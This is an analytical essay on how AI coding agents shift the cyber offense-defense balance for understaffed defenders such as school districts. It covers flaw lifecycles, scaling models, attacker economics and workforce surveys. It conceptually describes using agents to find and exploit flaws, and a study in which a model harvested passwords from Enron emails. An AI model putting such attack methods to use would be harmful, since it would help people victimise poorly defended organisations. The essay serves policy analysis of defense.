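# AI coding agents and the cyber offense-defense balance when defenders are short of labor

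## What the question asks, and how a software flaw becomes an attack or a repair

An AI coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps toward a goal, with little human direction. Software companies use these agents to build and repair programs. The same skill matters for computer security because software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities or flaws, let an outsider do things the system's owner never allowed. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to train models to understand and write code, and that this training carries over directly to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It also carries over to repairing them, so attackers and defenders can now get much the same AI labor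 from the same companies.

In a school district with one IT administrator, that person sets up the laptops, resets the passwords, keeps the network running and is, by default, the security team. Many districts are in roughly this position. CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey of US school technology leaders, found that 78% of very small districts had only one to three IT staff. The administrator can use the same coding agent as someone with little training who wants to extort money from a school. The agent can save some time for the administrator, who knows roughly what to do but has no time to do it. It can also supply some of the skill that the attacker, who does have time, lacks. The question is which of these two shortages it relieves more.

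This example involves a low-skill attacker, meaning someone who could not carry out the attack without tools or help from others. The district is what Murphy and Stone call a trailing-edge organization, one with old software, few security staff and slow patching. They contrast such organizations with firms like Google, which pay for strong security teams and can adopt new defenses quickly. In their account, trailing-edge organizations have often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, a protection that depends on attack labor staying expensive.

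### Four things that can shift

People usually frame the question as one about the offense-defense balance, which compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. The idea comes from military studies, where a rule of thumb holds that a land invader needs three times the defender's forces. In computer security, many people assume that the attacker has the easier job, but Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that there is no consensus. The costs are also hard to determine, and estimates for an offensive operation differ by six orders of magnitude. Formal models of the balance tend to assume that defenders strengthen their defenses as attacks increase, but Murphy and Stone object that many organizations don't do this until someone has broken in.

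Definitions of the balance vary too. One published by the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, compares the benefit of offense minus its cost with the benefit of defense minus its cost. The scale of measurement matters as much as the definition. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* separates five levels, from one system facing one threat up to cyberspace as a whole. A company can fend off its own attackers while security across the wider system gets worse. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable, and thinks it is more useful to ask how AI changes the current balance.

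Even then, "AI shifts the balance toward attackers" can mean at least four things: a successful attack now costs less relative to defense, which is the balance in the strict sense; any given attempt is more likely to succeed; more people are able to attack; or total harm goes up. These are easy to confuse, and they don't have to change in the same direction. The example below compares an invented year of attacks on schools before and after coding agents, with the schools spending the same amount on defense in both cases.

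| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People attacking | 100 | 500 |
| Attempts per person | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of one attempt | $1,000 | $100 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 1% |
| Successful attacks | 50 | 100 |
| Attackers' cost per success | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Total harm | $10 million | $8 million |

A success now costs the attackers half as much, so the balance in the strict sense has moved toward offense. Each attempt is only a fifth as likely to work, because the schools also have agents and close more of their flaws. Five times as many people attack and twice as many schools get hit, but total harm falls, only because the example assumes that schools recover faster and that the newcomers do less damage per break-in. If harm stayed at $200,000 per success, the total would double to $20 million. Because these rows point in different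 directions, someone could support either conclusion by reporting only one of them.

The cost per success also sets the minimum size of a worthwhile victim. Murphy and Stone describe the simplest model of an attacker's choice, in which nobody launches an attack that costs more than its expected return. If *c* is the cost of an attempt, *p* its chance of success and *V* the payoff from a success, the attack is worth making when *pV* > *c*, or equivalently when *V* > *c*/*p*. In the table, *c*/*p* falls from $20,000 to $10,000. A district that could pay at most a $15,000 ransom was not worth attacking before but is now, even though each attempt against it is more likely to fail. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) rests much of its case on this mechanism. It argues that agents do not need to be expert hackers to be effective, since they can probe thousands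 of targets at almost no extra cost, including niche systems that attackers used to ignore because each one took too much manual effort.

The simple model leaves out the risk of arrest and the limited supply of trained people. Murphy and Stone think both have further reduced attacks. An AI coding agent eases the shortage of trained people much more obviously than it lowers the risk of arrest.

### The life of one flaw

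A programmer's mistake leads to a break-in or a repair through a series of steps carried out by different people. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle flaws, lists the steps in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A hypothetical flaw can illustrate all of them.

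A volunteer writes a small open-source library that lets websites accept uploaded files. One function uses the file name the visitor supplies without checking it. A visitor who sends a specially formed name can therefore put a file outside the upload folder, in a place where the server will run it as a program. Nobody notices the flaw, and a company builds the library into a portal for parents. Several hundred school districts install the portal, including the district with the single administrator.

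Four years later somebody finds the flaw. If that person is a criminal, the chain can end there, with an attack. A vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available is called a zero-day. The administrator has no patch to install and can only limit the damage by other means, such as watching the server closely or taking the portal offline.

If a security researcher finds the flaw before an attacker does, the researcher reports it to the maintainer, the person responsible for the library, who in open source is often an unpaid volunteer. The researcher can also report it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which helps when a flaw affects many products.

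The next step is triage, which means checking whether the reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who must fix it. The maintainer has to recreate the conditions the report describes and test whether the attack works. A language model can produce a plausible but entirely wrong report in seconds, while a human expert needs hours or even days to review it, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). Anyone with access to a model can therefore overwhelm a maintainer with such reports, without skill and possibly without bad intent.

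The fix itself may be three lines long, but the maintainer still has to make sure that ordinary uploads keep working, and the researcher confirms that the hole is closed. If a stranger offered the patch, someone must read it with suspicion, because an attacker can hide a new flaw in an apparent repair. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reports lopsided costs here too, citing research in which the attack was about a thousand times cheaper than the defense and automated checks caught only around 62% of cases.

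The maintainer then discloses the flaw, which receives a CVE ID, a public identifier that lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorized organizations, many of them software vendors or open-source projects, assign these identifiers and publish the records, ideally when the flaw first becomes public. A record needs only the identifier, a prose description and at least one public reference.

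Once a fix is published, the flaw is an n-day, a vulnerability whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere. Administrators learn that there is a fix to install, and attackers can compare the old and new code to see which lines changed. Two intervals then matter. Patch latency is the time an organization takes to install a fix. Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known exploitation, and it is negative if exploitation came first.

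Installation takes time. The repaired library reaches schools only after the portal company builds it into a new version, tests that version and releases it. The administrator then has to see the notice, judge whether it is more urgent than that week's other work, find an hour when parents can do without the portal, install the update and check that nothing has broken. CERT/CC's table of roles assigns this last phase only to the deployer, not to the researcher, maintainer or coordinator.

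If an attacker gets to the district before the update does, the flaw may end up in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry: a CVE ID, reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw in a real attack, and a clear action that an affected organization can take. Ease of exploitation, scanning for vulnerable systems and a researcher's demonstration code do not count, but a failed attempt does, even one against a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to attract attacks. In early December 2026, the catalog held 1,814 entries with a repair deadline, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. Because the catalog includes only what somebody noticed and could document, it will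 tend to miss quiet attacks on victims who keep poor logs, and a district with one administrator may well be such a victim.

In June, CISA (2026) issued a directive that sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to deal with software flaws. CISA said AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation. The urgency of a fix depends on whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack would give. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that for the most serious categories, agencies have three calendar days to fix the vulnerable system, disable it or take it off the internet. Many other flaws get two weeks, and the least serious get up to two months. No such rule covers the school,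 though it could follow the same schedule voluntarily if its administrator had the time.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a model plus a surrounding program, often called a harness, that carries out some of what the model writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, a set of instructions and a list of available tools, such as one that runs commands on the computer. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user with no tool request.

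Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, describes how the agent might fix failing tests. It might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, using each result to choose the next step. The model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness condenses it into a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early in the session.

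The loop works best when a step has a quick and unambiguous result, such as a test that passes or fails. In the upload library example, an agent looking for the flaw can read the function, form a guess, run a private copy of the library with an odd file name, and see where the file is saved. An agent writing the repair can run the same check and look for the opposite result. An agent writing an exploit needs much the same feedback, which is why it is so hard to build an agent that helps only defenders.

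### Thinking, and everything else

Finding a flaw, reproducing a report, drafting a patch and writing an exploit mostly require thinking. One can do nearly all of this work on a copy of the software, where a failed attempt wastes only some computing time. Triage takes thinking too, but judging how serious a flaw is also requires knowing who uses the software and for what. Publication depends on several parties agreeing on a date. Installing the patch mainly involves permission, testing and downtime on a live system that people need.

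The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a similar distinction. AI can reduce the steps and time an attacker needs to do reconnaissance, find vulnerabilities and deceive staff. Validating alerts, coordinating a response and deploying patches are harder to speed up, because this work often spans several teams and systems and a careless change can do damage of its own. The design of coding agents reflects this difference. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that users can undo the edit, but Anthropic warns that this cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Users control those through permission settings. An administrator can give an agent permission to update the portal, but is still responsible if the update goes wrong on the evening that report cards come out.

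Attackers don't need permission, and a crash on the victim's server does them little harm. Lohn collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage, including two of this kind, that defense has to be reliable and that it has more bureaucracy. Lohn also found nine arguments for a defensive advantage, and some of them concern work that attackers would still have to do with better code. Attacks take time, and defenders can observe their own networks and decide how they are laid out. An intruder who has put a file on the school's server still has to search an unfamiliar network for records worth stealing without being noticed, and then get paid without getting caught.

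## How the balance moves when both sides gain labor

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance can move even when attackers and defenders grow at the same rate, because it depends on the total as well as the ratio between the two sides. By this argument, the balance could shift if both sides doubled their labor.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall. A country that can only afford to wall off half its border gains little, because an invader can go around the end. A wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. They think France's Maginot Line, which stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of its cost, may be a real case. If both France and Germany had spent twice as much, the war might have gone noticeably better for France.

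### Two sides searching the same software

In their model of software, an attacker and a defender search the same system for flaws. Any flaw the defender finds becomes useless to the attacker, so the attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender missed. The system has *N* flaws, the attacker spends *A* units of effort, the defender spends *D*, and one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker can then expect to hold this many usable flaws:

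*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The number of flaws an attacker can use is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. In a system with ten flaws, one unit of effort on each side gives the attacker 0.9 usable flaws. Five units each give 2.5, nine units each give 0.9 again, and ten units each give none. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker flaws the defender hasn't found. Later the defender has found nearly all of them, so few remain for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

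To expect one usable flaw out of ten, the attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort if the defender uses one, 2 if the defender uses five, and 10 if the defender uses nine. The attacker therefore needs only 40% of the defender's effort in the middle of the range, but more than the defender at either end. If the defender uses more than nine units, no amount of attacker effort is enough.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each unit of effort finds as much as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions in an appendix and concluded that reasonable changes leave the basic mechanism intact. They don't claim that it holds for every kind of conflict. For example, when a ship uses missiles to defend itself against missiles, larger arsenals on both sides probably keep helping the attacker, because some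 interceptors always miss and the defender can't fill the sky with them. The later phase, in which growth on both sides favors the defender, occurs only if the defender can cover every point of attack and covered points are safe.

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the model to automated tools for finding flaws, which in 2019 still missed some that people caught. They expected better tools to help attackers until the tools became good enough to help defenders, and they thought the short-term effect was ambiguous. They thought defenders would clearly benefit in the long run if they could find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. But this analysis treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, and in a school district, for example, a known flaw can remain unfixed.

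### Finding a flaw without fixing it

In a simplified version of the model, meant only as an illustration, a system has *N* flaws and each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*. On average, the attacker finds *N·p* flaws and the defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, which leaves the attacker with *N·p*·(1 − *p*). With 20 flaws, this is 1.8 when *p* is 0.1, 5 when it is 0.5, and about 0.2 when it is 0.99. As in the original model, the count rises and then falls as both sides get better at finding flaws.

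Now suppose that repair labor is scarce and the defender fixes only a share *r* of the flaws it finds before an attacker can use them. For an organization that runs other people's software, fixing includes installing the patch. The chance that the defender has found and fixed any given flaw is then *r·p*, and the attacker holds

*U* = *N·p*·(1 − *r·p*)

usable flaws. The table gives this number for a system with 20 flaws.

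| Share of found flaws fixed in time (*r*) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 8.5 | 13.9 |

The share of discovered flaws that the defender repairs matters more as both sides get better at searching. It hardly matters when both search badly, because the defender has found so little to repair, but it determines almost the whole outcome when both search almost perfectly. If the defender fixes 30% of the flaws it finds, the number the attacker can use rises from 1.9 to 13.9 as search improves, without falling at any point.

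The defensive phase disappears when the repair share *r* is one half or less. As *p* increases, *U* changes at the rate *N*·(1 − 2*r·p*), which is positive as long as *p* is below 1/(2*r*). If *r* is one half or less, 1/(2*r*) is at least 1, and *p* can't exceed 1 because it is a probability. Better search on both sides then never reduces the number of usable flaws.

A repair share somewhat above one half only guarantees that the count eventually falls from its peak. Perfect search leaves the defender better off than at a starting point *p*₀ only if *r* is greater than 1/(1 + *p*₀). If both sides start out finding half of the flaws, the defender must fix more than 67% of what it finds. If both start at 10%, it must fix more than 91%.

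Assuming a fixed share may also overstate how much a defender with very little staff can repair. An administrator who has time for three repairs a month still has time for only three when an agent finds twice as many flaws. If the defender can fix at most three of the 20 flaws in the relevant period, the attacker's count is 1.8 at *p* = 0.1 and 8.5 at *p* = 0.5, as in the bottom row of the table, and 16.8 at *p* = 0.99. Agents could also increase repair capacity, and the result depends heavily on whether they do.

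Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models repair as a queue. AI multiplies the rate at which a company's flaws are discovered, and a team with limited capacity works through those that need action. The backlog stays stable only if work arrives more slowly than the team can finish it. A team that receives two real flaws a week and can repair six could therefore keep up if discovery sped up less than threefold. In Faghani's model, overload also makes triage worse, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones.

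Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with discovery running eight times faster than normal. The risk score, which weights compromised systems by their importance, was 0.66 with repair capacity doubled, 0.83 with connections between systems weakened by 60%, and 0.62 with both. Faghani writes in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks built around hubs, but faster repair worked better in these runs, which used such a network. Faghani did not calibrate the model to a real company, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

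Two other queueing models disagree about what happens when both sides speed up equally. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the long-run distribution of open flaws stays the same when AI makes flaws arrive four times as fast and defenders deal with them four times as fast. But there are still four times as many attacks per year. If only the attackers speed up, backlogs and exploitation get much worse.

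*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) separates discovery from patching and finds that equal speedups don't generally preserve the balance. The slower of these two defensive steps limits the defense, and AI can change which one is slower. In the paper's numerical example, patching speeds up so much that discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits then grows without bound. An organization that patches promptly can therefore still lose if it rarely looks for flaws.

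### What the simple count leaves out

The two sides may not search equally well. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability *a* and the defender with probability *d*, the attacker holds *N·a*·(1 − *r·d*) usable flaws. AI companies can raise *d* first by giving defenders early access to a new model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists model access among the choices that will help determine the balance. But going from no defensive search to perfect search reduces the attacker's count by only *r*, the share of found flaws that the defender fixes. If that share is 30%, even an unlimited head start in searching removes at most 30% of the usable flaws. The attacker's search has no such cap, so doubling *a* doubles the count.

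The two sides may also find the same flaws more often than chance would predict. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought highly optimized tools might overlap more than human researchers do, which would help the defender. In the illustration, if both sides find the same half of the flaws, a defender who fixes everything it finds leaves the attacker with none, compared with five when the searches are independent. The overlap helps less when the defender can repair only 30% of what it finds, lowering the attacker's count from 8.5 to 7.

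New code adds new flaws, which makes the defensive phase harder to reach and to keep. Faghani's model includes a steady supply of new flaws from software releases, updates and configuration changes. In the model, a sudden improvement in search turns up many old flaws at once, but the stock of old flaws runs down, and over the long run flaws can't be found faster than people introduce them. A repair team that can keep up with new flaws could eventually clear the backlog, if it gets through the initial surge without a disaster.

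Flaws also differ in value. Suppose that 6 of the 20 flaws give an intruder control of the system and the other 14 do little. A defender who finds all 20 but has time to repair only 6 has a repair share of 30%, but could still remove most of the danger by fixing the 6 serious ones. Good triage can therefore make up for a lot of missing repair labor. The attacker may need only one good flaw. In the version where the defender fixes everything it finds, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw rises only modestly in the offensive phase, from 85% at *p* = 0.1 to nearly 100% at *p* = 0.5, then drops sharply in the defensive phase, to 18% at *p* = 0.99.

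A usable flaw doesn't guarantee a successful attack either, because other defenses may stand behind the faulty software. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a system with *n* layers of defense, each of which fails with probability *q*. If the failures are independent, an attempt gets through all the layers with probability *qⁿ*, and the chance that at least one of *M* independent attempts succeeds is

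*L* = 1 − (1 − *qⁿ*)^*M*

Each added layer of defense multiplies the number of attempts that the defender can withstand at the same risk. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a breach from five attempts to one in a thousand. To keep the same risk against five million attempts, the defender would need 17 more such layers, or would have to make the existing ten fail only about 11% of the time. Fewer than three times as many layers can therefore offset a millionfold increase in attempts, which is why Lohn concludes that modest improvements in defense can offset exponential growth in attacks.

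This is the best reason to doubt that cheap attack labor must overwhelm everyone. How much it helps a small organization is less clear. Three layers of the same quality would let through about 8% of attempts, so a dozen independent attempts would probably succeed at least once. Layers also cost money, annoy users and need someone to monitor them. Lohn also models attackers who learn from their failures. In that model, fifteen defenses keep the risk of a breach by 100,000 attackers below 5% if each defense takes an average of 20 attempts to break and has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The result assumes that whenever the defender catches an intruder, they can identify every broken defense from the logs and repair them all, which takes labor that many defenders lack.

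### Who becomes worth attacking

The discussion so far has assumed an attacker who is already interested in the system. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) asks why most people can ignore most security advice and still avoid regular harm. One reason is that there aren't enough criminals. With two billion people online, even two million attackers would face a thousand potential victims each. Another is that the expected gain from an attack has to cover the cost of finding a suitable victim, breaking in, and turning access into cash. Herley concludes that most assets escape exploitation because nobody targets them, even though they may be quite easy to break into.

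An attack on a small firm might have a 1% chance of yielding $10,000, which makes it worth $100 to the attacker on average. If the attack takes $300 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses $200 on average and has no reason to try. If an agent can do the same work for $5 of computing, the attacker makes $95 on average, or $950,000 across 10,000 such firms. Each firm was safe in practice and is now a target, even though its defenses, its data and the chance that any one attempt succeeds haven't changed.

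This depends on the agent replacing nearly all of the human work. If $120 of the original $300 pays for work that still needs a person, the cost falls only to $125 and attacking the firm remains unprofitable. Making most steps much cheaper may therefore not change who gets attacked, but a small further improvement can then expose many targets at once.

Herley distinguishes attacks that scale from those that don't. Mass phishing scales because sending twice as many emails takes hardly any more work. Researching each person's job and friends to write a convincing message doesn't scale, because twice as many victims take twice as much work. Herley's earlier paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that this second kind of attack is rare because it reaches so few people that it has to concentrate on unusually valuable victims, who are scarce. For example, fewer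 than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Agents can do much of the research and adaptation for each victim, which lets attacks that used to need a person's attention scale more like mass phishing.

A lower cost per attempt also lets attackers profit despite choosing victims less accurately. The 1% chance in the example assumes the attacker has already picked out a promising firm. Suppose only one firm in 10,000 would pay the $10,000. At $300 per attempt, the attacker breaks even if 3% of attempts succeed, so the signs the attacker looks for, such as an old software version, must be 300 times as common among firms that would pay as among the rest. At $5 per attempt, the break-even rate is 0.05%, and the signs only have to be five times as common. Herley points out that good screening is hard even in medicine, where a mammogram flags 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio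 of about 14.5. Screening of that quality would let the attacker profit at $5 per attempt but not at $300.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, extend this reasoning from victims to software. In their model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. This has protected less popular programs, such as a parents' portal that a few hundred school districts use.

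Carlini and colleagues also tested how cheaply a model can look for things worth stealing from particular people, using half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A language model found over 600 passwords with more than 95% precision, while a conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 with just under 70% precision. The scanner cost $1.50 for the whole collection. At 2025 prices, the cheapest models they priced cost roughly $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, which is very little for work that would otherwise require a person to read someone's mail.

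Unreliable models are a smaller problem for this kind of attacker than for a defender. Carlini and colleagues note that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. A hospital can't assume its losses would be that limited if 10% of automatic changes to its systems failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because they lack standard ways to check the tools' quality, and that attackers face no such constraint.

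The difficulty of getting paid may still limit how far the attacks spread. Herley describes how banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they notice them, so thieves have to recruit people, known as money mules, to receive the money and forward it in a form the bank can't recall. The business is short of mules rather than stolen passwords, so an agent that steals passwords more cheaply doesn't remove the limit. Ransomware has weakened this constraint, though, because the victim pays the attacker directly, and Carlini and colleagues describe a well-developed market in tools for running the extortion.

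Cheap attack labor makes the repair problem worse because it gives attackers reason to target organizations they used to ignore. Such an organization could once leave 14 exploitable flaws open for years with little harm, but it can now become a target before it has fixed any of them.

### Skill and organization

All of these models treat labor as a quantity that a side can simply increase. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the balance depends on how skillfully each side manages complex technology and how complicated its goals are. Slayton accepts that a large and complex system favors the attacker in a race to find randomly distributed flaws, but organizations can affect that race. A software maker can check for common errors before release, and a well-run defender can scan and update its systems continually. Slayton attributes most failures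 of defense to poor management, and much of the attackers' success to their simpler goals.

The main evidence is a study of Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment. In *Author’s Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. Skilled labor was the main cost on both sides. The attackers needed nuclear engineers and spies as well as programmers, because much of what they had to know about the centrifuges wasn't stored on any computer. The operation set Iran's enrichment program back by less than three months.

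These are order-of-magnitude estimates for one very unusual attack, and Slayton acknowledges that they are uncertain. Stuxnet is also a poor guide to attacks on schools, because encrypting a district's files for ransom is far simpler than quietly damaging centrifuges. More generally, the balance depends on who the opponents are and what each wants, so the same technology can help one defender and hurt another.

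In the repair-share illustration, two organizations each have 20 flaws, and better agents raise the chance that both the organizations and their attackers find each flaw from 50% to 90%. The first organization fixes 90% of the flaws it finds because it has people who can test an update and the authority to install it. The number of flaws its attackers can use falls from 5.5 to 3.4. The second has the same agent but only one overworked administrator, and it fixes 30% of what it finds. For this organization, the number rises from 8.5 to 13.1.

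## What the defender labor shortage is and how it is measured

The share of its flaws that an organization can repair depends heavily on how much skilled labor it has. ISC2 (2025), a nonprofit that certifies security professionals, used to publish the most commonly quoted measure of the labor shortage, a "workforce gap" between the number of cybersecurity workers the world needs and the number it has. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reported that the 2024 estimates were about 10.2 million needed and 5.5 million employed. With rounding, the gap was 4.8 million, 19% more than in 2023. The workforce had barely grown, and nearly all of the increase came from the estimate of need, which rose from 9.5 million.

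"Needed" meant the number of professionals that survey participants said their organizations required to secure themselves properly, whether or not anyone had approved or budgeted for the positions. Most participants were security staff, so they were estimating how many more colleagues they should have, and an overworked analyst has little reason to leave out hires that would cost more than the harm they prevent. The 4.8 million figure is therefore not a count of vacancies, although people have often read it that way.

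ISC2 published no estimate of the gap in 2025 because, it said, respondents in 2024 and 2025 had put the need for critical skills ahead of the need for more people. ISC2 didn't conclude that teams had enough staff. Only 34% of respondents said their organization had the right number of security workers, up from 30% the year before, and another 4% said it had too many.

### People, skills and time

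The 2025 survey covered 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces. Of these, 59% said their team had critical or significant skill needs, up from 44% in 2024. They named AI most often (41%), followed by cloud security (36%). Some of the rise may therefore come from new demands on teams whose skills have not declined.

In the survey, 88% of respondents reported at least one significant consequence of a skills shortage. About a quarter reported oversights in procedures, a quarter had seen underqualified people put into roles, and 24% reported misconfigured systems. A misconfigured system can let an attacker in, but the 88% figure does not measure break-ins. Respondents also judged for themselves whether a shortage had caused each problem, and well-staffed teams misconfigure systems too.

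SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) presents a smaller survey that the institute, a security training company, ran with its certification body GIAC. Of the 947 respondents, 56% were in North America, most were security leaders, and 16% worked in human resources or recruitment. When made to choose the bigger problem, 60% picked "not having the right staff" over "not enough staff". A year earlier the two answers had been four percentage points apart. Rob T. Lee, the institute's head of research, took this as evidence that talk of millions of unfilled jobs misses the more fundamental problem.

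The forced choice between skills and headcount makes them look more separate than they are. When SANS Institute asked what kept teams from training, 60% named lack of time due to workload as the greatest barrier. Such a team reports a skills gap, but another employee would help close it by freeing somebody to spend a week training. The administrator of a small school district could reasonably give either answer. Organizations that sell training and certificates also benefit when the problem is seen as one of skills. That doesn't make the answers wrong, but it is a reason to check how these organizations worded the question.

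A 2025 survey by ISACA, a professional association that also sells certificates, asked more directly about staffing and found that 55% of security teams were understaffed and 65% had unfilled positions (ISACA, 2025). An unfilled position is better evidence of a shortage than an opinion about need, because an employer has usually agreed to pay for it. But the 65% figure counts a team of fifty with one vacancy the same as a team of two with one vacancy. Employers were also doing less to fill posts from their own staff, with 29% training people from outside security to move into it, down from 41% a year earlier.

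The association's 2026 survey had 1,800 respondents worldwide. Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* (2026) reports that 39% called their security organization somewhat underfunded and 16% significantly underfunded. Mascellino's *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (2026) reports that 56% of the European respondents said their teams were understaffed. The worldwide figure in 2025 was 55%, but the two figures cover different populations, so they can't show a trend.

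### The fall in job postings

Recruitment firm CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US cybersecurity postings from January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in the four years the firm has covered. This decline may seem surprising if more than half of security teams lack people.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the year chosen for comparison. Postings rose 31% between 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that the firm's researchers could not tell whether employers now want fewer security workers or whether 2025 was unusually strong. Postings in the three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another, so they seem to have settled at a lower level rather than kept falling.

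By contrast, *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that demand for security jobs in the G7 countries grew 9.5% in the six months to March 2026. SiliconANGLE specifies that the comparison is with the same six months a year earlier. The figure comes from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of technology, consulting and recruitment companies, which used data from Cornerstone and Indeed.

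The different periods can't explain the disagreement. Subtracting CyberSN's nine-month totals from its full-year totals gives about 72,000 US postings in the last quarter of 2025, down 23% from 93,000 a year earlier. Postings were also lower than a year earlier in eight of the first nine months of 2026, and therefore in at least two of the three months from January to March. So US postings were below their year-earlier level during most or all of the half-year in which the G7 series rose. Either the other six countries grew enough to outweigh the United States, or the two sources collect and classify advertisements very differently. Until someone reconciles them, neither is a firm basis for a claim about demand across rich countries.

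In the consortium's data, postings with senior titles grew 65% and those with junior titles 5.9%. Cisco, which founded the consortium, attributes this largely to a mismatch between what entry-level candidates can do and what security teams now require. Employers do seem to want experience, but these growth rates describe a small part of the market. Markovic reports that about 6.7% of postings have a senior title and 0.7% a junior one. If those shares apply to the same six months as the growth rates, senior titles account for a little under a third of the total growth.

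The kind of work advertised has changed too. CyberSN's breakdown of postings by function implies that US postings for defense, which includes security analysts, fell from about 129,000 in the first nine months of 2023 to 98,000 in the same months of 2026. Postings in governance, risk and compliance, which includes writing policies and documenting that an organization follows the rules, rose from about 26,000 to 35,000. Regulation probably contributed to this change. In the SANS Institute survey, the share of organizations whose hiring was affected by regulatory directives rose from 40% to 95% in a year. Compliance analysts may force an organization to patch faster, but other staff still have to install the patches.

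### Why teams can be short of staff while postings fall

The surveys and the postings measure different things, so both can be accurate. The table shows how four versions of the same hypothetical school district would appear in each. The headcount gap, as ISC2 used to calculate it, is the number of people the district says it needs minus the number it has.

| The district's situation | Headcount gap | Job posting | Skill need |
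|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a second administrator, has the money, finds nobody suitable | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Wants a second administrator, has no money | 1 | No | Possibly |
| Has two administrators, neither of whom can test a server update | 0 | No | Yes |
| Wants a second administrator, but holds off to see what an AI agent can do | 1 | No | Possibly |

The first row is what people usually mean by a shortage, a lack of qualified applicants. There is decent evidence for it among experienced staff. In the SANS Institute survey, 55% of senior hires took six months or longer. Asked which posts were hardest to fill, 27% of respondents named those for people with over 15 years' experience, the most common answer, and 4% named entry-level posts. Employers who can't find experts may therefore be turning away beginners who could have become experts.

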